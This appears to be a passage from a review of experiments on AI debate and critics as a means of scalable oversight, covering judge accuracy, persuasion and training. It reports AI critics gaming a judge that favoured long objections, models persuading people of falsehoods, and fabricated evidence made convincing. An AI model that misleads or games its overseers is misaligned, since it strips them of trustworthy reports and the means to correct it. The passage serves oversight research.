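Many experiments also compare debate with a poor alternative, a single adviser who must defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises several in which judges did worse with such an adviser than with a debate. Human advisers caused many of the judges' mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that a confidently wrong adviser sharply reduced AI judges' accuracy, while debate kept it steadier.

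Elasky and colleagues made a fairer comparison. One AI proposed its own solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. They tested five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, and scored the judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two.

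In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The critic could often point to something easy to verify, such as an input on which the program failed. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish that these differences explain the results.

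*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied 507 people judging claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). However, the debate group began below chance, so confusing them into guessing at random would have produced about half the gain. Combining several people's judgements by a vote weighted by confidence did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

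The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this may have been chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A weak judge may do better if the two AIs cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which they work through their disagreement together. It beat debate by an average of 6.3 per cent with the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones.

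Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when models train to win it. They added a critic to their mathematics experiment and rewarded it when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without the critic and 77.3 per cent when training rewarded correct answers directly. More importantly, the share stayed near its peak instead of declining.

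This worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Many of the solutions were probably correct, so the critic must often have won by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this by default. Rewarding an opponent for exposing lies also rewards it for claiming to find lies that aren't there.

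### Does the truth have an advantage?

Debate depends on the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) gives this idea some support, since models were most persuasive when defending positions they believed. However, they sometimes produced better and more elaborate arguments for positions they didn't believe.

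Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisers on questions that participants had answered confidently. Human advisers persuaded participants 65 per cent of the time when they argued for the truth and 33 per cent when they argued for a falsehood. GPT-5 did so 78 and 63 per cent of the time, which made it about as persuasive with falsehoods as the human advisers were with the truth. The gap between GPT-5's two results was not quite statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to show that arguing for the truth helps human advisers more than it helps AI.

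Conversation seems to give the truth its advantage. In another of their experiments, participants who never learned the right answers accepted 81 per cent of true advice and 48 per cent of false advice when they could discuss it, but 25 per cent of true advice and 32 per cent of false advice when they saw only a recommendation. The advantage also disappeared on questions where participants had little confidence in their own answers. An overseer who knows something about the subject can use a discussion to expose a lie, but one who knows almost nothing may gain little from it.

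### How much work did it take?

These experiments required very different amounts of searching. GPT-4.5 persuaded people to abandon correct answers with no preparation, and one round of revision made fabricated evidence convincing to GPT-5. Wen and colleagues' models needed a few thousand training problems. Only the attack on KataGo took a large search, and people could then repeat it by hand.

None of the experiments measures how quickly finding misleading evidence gets harder as the check improves. The closest evidence is from Kenton and colleagues, who found that a model learned to exploit a weaker judge sooner, and that an extra round of debate could make up for the judge's weakness. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the AI's success rate was 84 per cent on questions people were unsure about and 42 per cent on questions they had answered correctly and confidently.
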